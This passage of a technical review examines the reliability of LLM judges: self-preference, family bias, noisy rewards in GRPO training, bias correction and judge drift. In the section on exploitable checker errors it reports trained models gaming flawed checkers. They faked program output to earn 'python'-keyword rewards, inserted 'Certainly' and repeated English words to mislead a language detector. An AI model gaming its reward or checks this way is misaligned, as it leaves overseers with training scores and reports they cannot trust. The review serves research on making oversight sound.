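To illustrate this, the researchers used GPT-4, which has 84% accuracy on MMLU, to mark Claude Sonnet and two hypothetical better versions of it. They created these by correcting enough of Claude's wrong answers to raise its accuracy by 5 points in one version and 10 in the other. GPT-4's labels ranked the three in reverse order. Among real models, a better one still misses some questions that a weaker one gets right, so the researchers also had Llama 3 70B, which has 79% accuracy, mark the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. Its labels scrambled the ranking but did not fully reverse it.

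A much less accurate judge did better, preserving both rankings almost perfectly. It was right only 60% of the time, but its errors were random and didn't depend on which model it was marking. This is the best case for a noisy judge, although it takes a lot of data. On yes-or-no questions, such a judge has a J of 0.2 and needs about 19,000 verdicts on each system to distinguish a true gap of 5 points from zero.

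A judge that usually agrees with people can still rank systems incorrectly. If it agrees with the truth 85% of the time on each system, it can overrate one by 15 points and underrate another by 15. Without further assumptions, an overseer can rely on its ranking only when the systems are more than 30 points apart. To guarantee the correct order for systems 2 points apart, the judge has to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time on each one.

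### Favouring its own answers

Llama 3 70B was also one of the ten models it marked, and its labels counted all its own answers as correct. Judges that assess free-form answers can also favour their own, though less completely, but this self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve to win. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers and found that much of stronger models' self-preference was for answers that were objectively better. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly where the judge itself did the task badly.

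Several methods are meant to separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the judge's scores for its own answers and subtracts trusted scores for the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also compares the judge with an independent one, but uses a regression to account for some judges giving higher scores to all systems.

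*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Models from four families wrote answers to 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge marked its own answers, so the study measures a judge's preference for answers from other models in its family. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, counting ties and verdicts that changed with the order as half a win.

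| Answers from | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Every family did 3.4 to 8.4 points better with its own judge. A more obvious method compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. By that measure, Qwen's judge had a bias of 16 points and Yi's had almost none. But the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers, and Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest.

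The family effect stayed about the same when the researchers used human verdicts to control for quality. Familiar wording may explain part of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to that judge per token, and accounting for this reduced the effect by 61%. The researchers don't treat this as proof of a cause, since some other property could make a text both predictable and good. The models are old and open-weight, so the effect sizes may not apply to current commercial judges.

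*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested newer judges on criteria that a program can check. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, GPT-5 judged whether code passed each test. When code failed, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in code from unrelated models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, the highest of the 12 judges, so overall accuracy did not reveal this bias. Stronger models' failures may be harder to spot, which could inflate the ratio, but when cases were grouped by difficulty, GPT-5's ratio remained between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and fell to zero only in the easiest.

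On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, measured against a panel of judges and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick showed no preference for itself. *UDA* (2025) found an even wider range on another benchmark, from judges that underrated their own answers by 38% to judges that overrated them by 90%. An overseer therefore can't correct for self-preference by subtracting the same amount from every judge's scores for its own answers.

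### How much of it is ordinary error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. A judge that couldn't answer a question may also fail to recognise the right answer, and would then often choose a wrong one whoever wrote it. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They counted only the extra support for the judge's own answer as self-preference.

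Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers a 36% chance of being better than the right ones, but it gave other models' wrong answers almost the same chance. Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance, and 19 points of that remained after the control. The effect that remained was generally larger for bigger models.

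This result fits the GPT-5 finding, because Pombal and colleagues also compared the judge's errors on its own failures with its errors on other models' failures. Together, the studies suggest that self-preference is real but smaller and less widespread than in early figures. Their findings on how to reduce it are less consistent. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that long reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference rose in Qwen models.

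### Judges and similar models

A judge from another company can still favour a system that makes the same mistakes as it does. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they agree than their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

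Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5.

Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlations between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, though on the multiple-choice version Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which makes it harder to find a neutral judge.

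Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to reduce self-preference. In medical comparisons, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that revealing this information reduced self-preference by only about 8%. A mixed panel helps more, though Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced self-preference without removing it. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the competing systems changed 18.5% of the outcomes relative to a balanced panel. Even a balanced panel cancels favouritism only if every family favours itself equally, and in their data Gemma's self-preference was more than twice Llama's.

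Labelling a random sample from each system, as in the earlier check on calibration curves, can reveal any of these biases. It also detects when a judge is uniformly more lenient towards one system, which ΔJ does not.

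## Selecting and training models with a flawed judge

In the tasks so far, the overseer used the judge's scores only to measure outputs, so the judge's errors distorted the estimate but didn't change the outputs. An overseer can also use the scores to choose between outputs or to train the model that writes them. Both uses favour whatever the judge overrates, so a systematic bias can do more damage than random error, even if the bias would be easy to correct in a measurement.

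### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a chatbot writes 16 answers to a question, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. All 16 deserve a score of 0.40. Judge B from the earlier example scores them with no bias and independent, roughly normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.30. The answer with the largest positive error wins. The largest of 16 normal draws averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so on average B overrates the winner by 1.77 × 0.30 = 0.53 and gives it about 0.93.

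B's scores are unbiased for any answer the overseer picks in advance, but too high on average for the answer B picks. This overrating grows with the number of candidates, from 0.31 with 4 candidates to 0.75 with 100. To find out how good the selected answers are, the overseer has to score them again with an independent judge or a person. Rerunning B removes only part of the overrating. If 65% of B's error variance repeats on every run, as in the study of Brazilian essays, the second score is still 0.34 too high on average.

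The top-scoring answer can be a good choice even if its score is too high. If the answers' true quality has a standard deviation of 0.20, B's pick is on average 0.20 better than a random answer, while a perfect judge's pick would be 0.35 better. Judge A's pick is 0.34 better, because A has little noise and its constant leniency cancels out, as it does when comparing systems.

A bias that depends on a feature of the answer is much worse. Suppose judge C's only error is adding 0.40 to the scores of answers with a confident tone. The 10% of answers with this tone deserve 0.40, and the rest deserve 0.60. C's average bias is only 0.04.

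| Candidates | Chance that C picks a confident answer | Average quality of C's picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 34% | 0.53 |
| 16 | 81% | 0.44 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 0.40 |

With C, more candidates make the result worse. B would pick a confident answer less than 10% of the time, regardless of the number of candidates. Subtracting C's average bias of 0.04 from every score changes none of its choices. To correct the bias, the overseer has to know that a confident tone affects C's scores and adjust only the scores of answers with that tone.

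Small tests may not reveal such a problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result that the accuracy of selection from many candidates depends on how the judge behaves at thresholds so strict that almost no bad answers pass. Measurements with few candidates can't predict that accuracy.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Reinforcement learning repeats this kind of selection many times. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program or an AI judge gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each answer's difference from the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

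If a checker has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and random errors, good answers earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3. When half the answers are good, the group average is 0.6, so a good answer earns on average 0.3 more than the group average and a bad one 0.3 less. With a perfect checker, both differences would be 0.5. In general, the expected gap between the rewards of good and bad answers is sensitivity − (1 − specificity), which is Youden's J. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As long as J is positive, the signal still favours good answers. A constant leniency cancels out here too.

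*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory of training on this result. If J is positive, the share of bad answers falls towards zero, and noise changes only the speed of learning. Training with a J of 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. If J is zero, the share of bad answers doesn't move in any particular direction, and if J is negative, it rises towards 100%.

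The researchers tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests checked each program, and they flipped the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after training, averaged over five runs.

| J | Bad programs accepted | Good programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
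| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The sign of J had the predicted effect. But training stopped after two passes through the problems, so the experiment can't show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

At a J of 0.3, false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. This may be because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When about 13% of programs are good, that standard deviation is roughly 0.19 if the judge makes only false rejections and 0.44 if it makes only false acceptances, so the first updates are more than twice as large with false rejections. Late in training, when most programs are good, the theory predicts that false rejections do more harm.

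### How much random error training tolerates

Other experiments cast doubt on the claim that noise affects only speed. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with random errors in the rewards. The errors lowered the models' accuracy even when the models wrote many more answers per question.

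One reason for a lasting loss is the KL penalty, which many training set-ups use to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Training settles where this penalty balances the reward signal. Random errors weaken the signal but not the penalty, so training settles on a worse model, and longer training doesn't improve it. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues proved this for their version of GRPO in *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025).

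The loss varied widely in the experiments, even at the same J. At a J of 0.3, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark and Qwen3-4B lost 27. An overseer therefore can't predict the loss from random errors using J alone.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found much greater tolerance in one model. They flipped the rewards for whole questions, so that only wrong answers to those questions earned a reward. With 40% of questions flipped, Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped to zero with only 30% of questions flipped, although J was still 0.4.

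Qwen's result may reflect the model more than the noise. In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded stock phrases of careful reasoning and ignored the answers, yet the model's accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. It later fell because the model kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. They conclude that training mostly drew out abilities the model already had.

The benchmark is also a weak test for Qwen models. Gupta and Joshi report that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, could reconstruct 55% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that the problems were in its training data. Random rewards raised this model's score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

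The results also conflict on whether flipping whole questions is worse than flipping single answers. Lv and colleagues argue that flips on single answers only slow learning. But according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found in *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* that flipping 10% of single answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered them by less than 2 points.

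Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on open-ended questions with three reward models, which were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. GPT-4o then compared the resulting chatbots. The one trained with the 85%-accurate reward model beat the one trained with the 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65%-accurate model by 25%. The least accurate reward model also bunched its scores around 0.5, so its low accuracy may not be the only reason its chatbot did worse.

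### Random and exploitable errors

When rewards are flipped at random, the errors have no pattern for the model to learn. But real judges' errors often depend on features of the answer, and the model can learn to produce those features. An error is exploitable if the judge systematically accepts a certain kind of bad answer and the model can produce such answers often enough for training to reinforce them.

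Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared the two kinds of error on a task with known answers. Models added and subtracted three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program checked their answers, and the researchers built one kind of error at a time into the program. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using four answers to each of 64 questions per step. Both models started at roughly 20% accuracy. The table gives their accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

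| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that contain a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
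| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers describe three outcomes. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up close to the accuracy it would have reached with a correct checker. Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly caused delays, though OLMo finished well below its best in two of those runs. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level, as it did with near misses and "Certainly". In a collapse, accuracy rises and then falls, almost to zero in the "python" case.

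The near-miss rule shows how a plateau develops. By about step 50, nearly all of the models' wrong answers were close enough for the checker to accept. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from. This change in the models' answers had pushed the checker's specificity, and therefore J in the earlier formula, towards zero. Random errors can't make J fall this way because their rates stay the same whatever the model writes.

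The two keyword rules had such different effects because adding a keyword could change the rest of the answer. Under the "Certainly" rule, the models put the word at the start and mostly continued with correct arithmetic. Under the "python" rule, they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so training rewarded them for not doing the calculation.

### Conditional advantage and initial frequency

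Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain the trigger. An answer's true advantage is its correct reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two of four answers are right. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in one right answer and two wrong ones, its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33.

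To test whether this number predicts the outcome, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5–15% of OLMo's answers before training. They then trained the model once for each phrase, with a checker that accepted any answer containing it. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
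| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus even when they were rare, because they spread together with correct answers. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but if they were rare, they tended to die out before training could reinforce them. The last two phrases in the table have almost the same conditional advantage, but one barely affected training and the other ruined it.

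The checker's error rate was much less predictive. In one test, the researchers halved the near-miss range so that the checker accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value. This checker made fewer errors at the start than the symmetric one, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. The one-sided rule probably taught the model to aim too high or too low.

The same judge error can affect two models differently. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so the rule about that word did no harm. But the near-miss rule made its accuracy collapse at most settings, while the base models' accuracy only plateaued. Testing a judge on one model's outputs therefore doesn't show how safe it is for training another model.

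### Why false rejections did less harm

A model can avoid a systematic false rejection by writing correct answers in a different form, and only correct answers earn a reward. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that misled the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but it took longer than with the formatting rule.

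False rejections do lasting harm when the model can't avoid them. If a checker rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't learn that subject. False rejections that occur naturally can also lower a model's score. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xu and colleagues raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5 by repairing a rule-based checker's false rejections.

Errors of the same kind also did less harm when they were less consistent. When the "python" rule worked only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit the rule, and accuracy rose almost as it did with a correct checker. At that rate, a fake program earns 0.5 on average, so a model that gets more than half of its sums right earns more by doing the arithmetic.

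The arithmetic task is simple and the errors are artificial, but the main pattern held with three training algorithms, three random seeds and the larger OLMo3-32B. Studies of real checkers give mixed results. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 training runs by Li, Wu and Liu with one AI judge collapsed on mathematics as the model learned to submit mostly empty outputs. But Zhang found that incomplete unit tests inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on new problems, and the inflation didn't grow over 800 steps. Wang, Hao and colleagues built eight biases into judges, and models exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

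Judges that score each step of an answer can have the same problem. *VeriGate* (Agrawal et al., 2026) found that training directly on such a judge's scores raised those scores, but a separate check of the final answers showed no improvement. For one small model, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31%. An overseer therefore needs an independent check to detect when a model is getting worse while its training scores rise.

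### Occasional use of a correct checker

Overseers often have a reliable check that is too expensive to use on every answer, such as review by a human expert. Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of such a check is enough by replacing the faulty checker with the correct one at regular intervals.

Using the correct checker on one step in ten largely turned the plateaus into delays, but it only slowed the "python" collapse. Preventing that collapse took the correct checker on every second step, which would be expensive if a person had to mark the answers.

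The repair worked, but in most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so from then on the models learned only from the steps that used the correct checker.

### Subtracting a known bias from the reward

If an overseer knows a judge's error rates, correcting each reward seems an obvious solution. El Mansouri and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to single verdicts:

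corrected reward = (reward − (1 − specificity))/J.

For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the corrected reward is 0.7/0.6 = 1.17 for an acceptance and −0.3/0.6 = −0.50 for a rejection. Good answers then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

This correction has no effect in standard GRPO, because subtracting the group average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor 1/J. The researchers therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without errors. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, keeps the factor 1/J, which makes every update larger. If all questions share one pair of error rates, the correction is equivalent to giving the reward more weight against the KL penalty. It doesn't change which answers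 in a group count as better.

To estimate the error rates of real reward models, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training questions and corrupted half of the correct answers. One reward model for mathematics accepted only 2.0% of bad answers but rejected 39.2% of good ones. These are the results with Dr. GRPO:

| Task and reward model | Model trained | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
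| Mathematics, AceMath-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.5% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, AceMath-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 70.9% | 73.2% |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B | 64.0% | 68.5% |
| Mathematics, Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 72.6% | 74.9% |
| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | 8.6% | 8.7% |
| Code, RM-Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 9.0% | 10.5% |

Correction helped every time, but the smaller gains may be due to chance. Gupta and Joshi note that the results come from single runs or a narrow range of models. By the paper's algebra, GRPO runs with the reward correction alone should match the uncorrected runs, but accuracy differed by 3.7 points with one reward model and 0.8 with the other.

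*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections for verifier errors. One needs both error rates. The other needs only the rate of false rejections, which a small model can estimate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the second method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false rejections depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points.

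Both methods assume that the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Zhu and Kang tested the second method with answer keys that contained the model's own typical mistakes, and it failed even when given the true error rates. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method with a judge that accepts wrong answers in a way the model can exploit.

There is little reason to expect them to work in that case. Suppose a judge's only error is to accept every answer that contains a certain keyword, and 1% of bad answers contain it before training. The overseer measures a specificity of 0.99, and the correction changes almost nothing. If the model then learns to use the keyword in every answer, specificity and J both fall to zero. New labels would reveal the failure, but the judge would now accept every answer, so its verdicts would contain no information about which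 answers are good.

An overseer who knows the keyword can ignore the judge's verdict whenever the keyword appears, or subtract the keyword's bonus if its size is known. The length corrections for reward models work this way, and they produced better chatbots. But the overseer has to find each exploitable feature, preferably before the model learns to use it.

Retraining the judge on known weaknesses has the same limitation. Gupta and Joshi report that Li, Wu and Liu retrained their judge on inputs that had fooled it. With the retrained judge, the average number of false acceptances in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and no run collapsed because of them. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

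## How a judge's bias drifts and how the change is detected

A judge's error rates can change even when nobody trains a model on its verdicts. The company behind the judge may update it, an engineer may edit its prompt, or users may start asking different questions. Any such change is drift if it makes an earlier correction for the judge's bias wrong. Drift is easy to overlook because the new scores can look as plausible as the old ones.

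In the earlier example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passed 60% of a model's answers, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gave the true figure of 50%. Now suppose an update raises the judge's specificity to 0.9. The judge passes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 50% of the answers, which is exactly right. But an overseer who still applies the old correction gets

(0.50 + 0.70 − 1)/0.60 = 0.33.

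The judge has improved, but the corrected figure is now 17 points too low. The model seems to have become much worse since last month, when the figure was 50%. The confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem, because it accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the judge. With 1,000 verdicts and 100 calibration outputs of each kind, the interval runs from about 22% to 45%.

In general, if the sensitivity changes by Δv and the specificity by Δw, the old correction is wrong by

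[θΔv − (1 − θ)Δw]/J,

where θ is the true rate and J is the old Youden's J. The same drift therefore does more damage to the corrected figures of a weak judge.

### New judge versions

Sunkavalli's study of essay marking included five pairs of older and newer models, each pair from one company. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting any scores. All five changes shifted the average mark by more than chance could explain, on a scale of 0 to 1000:

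| Change of judge | Shift in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

One update made Sonnet more lenient and the next made it much stricter, so past updates don't predict the direction of the next one. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its marks would have fallen by 133 points with no change in the essays.

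The judges' agreement with human marks changed in four of the five cases. Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same, which would have hidden the drift from anyone who tracked only agreement. But even a change in agreement doesn't show whether the judge has become stricter or more lenient, or by how much.

All the judges ran on one cloud platform, so changes in its software may have caused part of these shifts. An overseer also can't always keep using an old version, since Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 during the study. An overseer can avoid both problems by running an open-weight judge on its own hardware, but the judge's error rates can still drift for other reasons.

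### Changed prompts

Many judge prompts include a few worked examples with their verdicts. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the balance of these verdicts affects the judge. Llama 3.1 8B decided whether answers to questions about videos matched the reference answers. The researchers kept the answers fixed and swapped the four examples in the prompt. The table gives the share of 200 answers that the judge accepted in each of two datasets.

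| Examples with an "accept" verdict | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Three accepted examples in the prompt pushed the judge 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human verdicts, but three rejected examples did not push it below them. With one accepted example, the judge was nearly unbiased on NExT-QA only because its 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections almost cancelled. If an overseer had calibrated the judge with that prompt and then switched to the one with three accepted examples, the Rogan–Gladen formula would have estimated that 135% of the answers were good. The overseer would see that this figure is impossible, but a smaller shift would produce a wrong estimate that still looked plausible.

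The evidence for this asymmetry is thin because only one set of examples had three acceptances, and that set also had a different mix of question types. Prompts with a single example showed a similar pattern, with acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher when the example was an accepted answer. The judge is also small and old, so the effect may be weaker in current models. Balancing the examples is still worthwhile because it takes no extra effort and, as Ahmad and colleagues note, developers usually pick good answers as examples, which is the kind of example that caused the inflation.

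Larger judges also respond to changes in their instructions. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) told Gemini 3.1 Pro to keep the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On a 0–1 scale, this lowered the average score for chatbot answers by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of five criteria, and the average for summaries by 0.10 to 0.23. An overseer who measured the new prompt's effect on chatbot answers and used it to correct the summaries would therefore correct them by too little. In Sunkavalli's study, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones made some judges stricter and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human marks.

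### Changed cases and stronger models

A judge can also drift when neither the model nor its prompt changes. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) had judges rate streams of 500 replies from a shopping chatbot on a scale of 1 to 5. The mix of good and bad replies in each stream changed abruptly after the first 214. At intervals, an optimiser rewrote the judge's prompt so that its scores would match the human ratings collected so far.

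In one type of stream, a GPT-5.4-nano judge with a rewritten scoring rubric was off by 0.37 points just before the change, 58% less than with the original prompt. Just after the change, it was off by 0.66 points, 12% more than with the original prompt. Adapting to the old cases seems to have made the judge worse on the new ones. By the end of the stream, further rewriting had reduced the error to 0.52 points, 25% less than with the original prompt.

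Other methods performed better, and the best one depended on the judge model. Rewriting the rubric as soon as recent errors became large, rather than on a fixed schedule, also lowered the average error over the whole stream from 0.53 to 0.47. Kleinkop and colleagues assumed that a reliable human rating arrives immediately after every reply, but an overseer rarely has such ratings.

A judge's bias can also drift when the models it marks become stronger, possibly because their mistakes are harder to spot. Zhou, Xu and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Joshi, tested a judge that works without an answer key (*Variation in Verification*, 2026). As the models it marked became stronger, its specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Harder questions alone can therefore lower a judge's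 sensitivity.

Suppose this judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 throughout, and the overseer calibrated it when its specificity was 0.68. A newer model is right 80% of the time, and the judge's specificity on its answers is 0.17. The judge passes 89% of the answers, and the old correction raises this to an estimated accuracy of 98%. The overseer could detect the error by labeling some of the new answers, but would also find that J has fallen from 0.58 to 0.07, which is too low for recalibration to make the judge useful again.

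### Corrections that survive a changed true rate

The share of good outputs can change while the judge's error rates stay the same, for example when a new model is better than the old one. Lee and colleagues list what has to stay the same for each correction to remain unbiased. One of these corrections, conditional calibration, takes the labelled outputs that received a given verdict and replaces that verdict with the share of them that people found good. With a pass-or-fail judge and unlimited verdicts, it gives the same estimate as PPI++.

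The next table applies the methods to the judge with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7. The overseer calibrated it when half the outputs were good, and the samples are so large that sampling error is negligible. In one case, the true rate falls to 20% and the judge stays the same. In the other, the true rate stays at 50% and the judge's specificity rises to 0.9.

| Method, with old labels | What has to stay the same | Estimate when the true rate is 20% | Estimate when specificity is 0.9 (true rate 50%) |
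|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Nothing, but the judge's mistakes must cancel | 42% | 50% |
| Labels alone | The share of good outputs | 50% | 50% |
| PPI | The judge's average error | 32% | 40% |
| PPI++ | The share of good outputs among those passed and among those rejected | 39% | 44% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 20% | 33% |

As before, only Rogan–Gladen gives the right answer when the true rate falls, but it has the largest error when the judge changes. With a fresh random sample of labels from the new stream, PPI and PPI++ are right in both cases.

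Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen assumption is realistic because overseers usually apply the same judge and prompt to both sets. The drop in specificity from 0.68 to 0.17 shows that using the same judge and prompt isn't always enough. Lee and colleagues also discuss a weaker assumption, that the error rates stay the same among outputs with similar features, such as length. Under this assumption, if a judge is more lenient towards long answers and the new model writes more of them, the overseer can estimate the error rates separately for long and short answers.

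### Anchor cases

The simplest way to detect a change in the judge is to have it rescore an anchor set, a fixed collection of cases with human labels. Because the cases and labels stay the same, a lasting shift in the scores must come from the judge, its prompt or the software that runs it.

When the overseer knows about an update in advance, they can have both versions score every anchor and compare the scores with a paired test. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in 4–6% of tests. Detecting the 19-point shift between the two Opus versions took about 100 essays. Sunkavalli added this analysis after finalizing the original plan, so it is exploratory.

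Detecting a shift this way doesn't require human labels, since it only compares the two versions. With labels, the overseer can tell which version is closer to the truth and correct the new one. Correcting each Sonnet version with 100 labelled essays removed the false 133-point decline on average. In a single use, the remaining error had a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

Drift is much easier to detect in a judge with little noise. Suppose the average scores of judges A and B from the earlier example each shift by 0.05, and the random errors of the old and new versions are independent. Detecting the shift with 80% probability takes about 16 anchors for A and about 570 for B. An overseer who prefers B because it is unbiased therefore needs far more anchors to check that it stays unbiased than one who uses A needs to check for the same shift.

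### Tests that allow continuous checking

Providers don't always announce updates, so an overseer may want to check the anchors continuously. Repeating an ordinary test doesn't work, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. In Li's experiments, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, repeated after every new anchor score, raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams where nothing changed.

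Li uses a test that works like a series of bets. To detect a judge that has become more lenient:

1. Before monitoring starts, score all the anchors and record the average gap between the judge's scores and the human labels.
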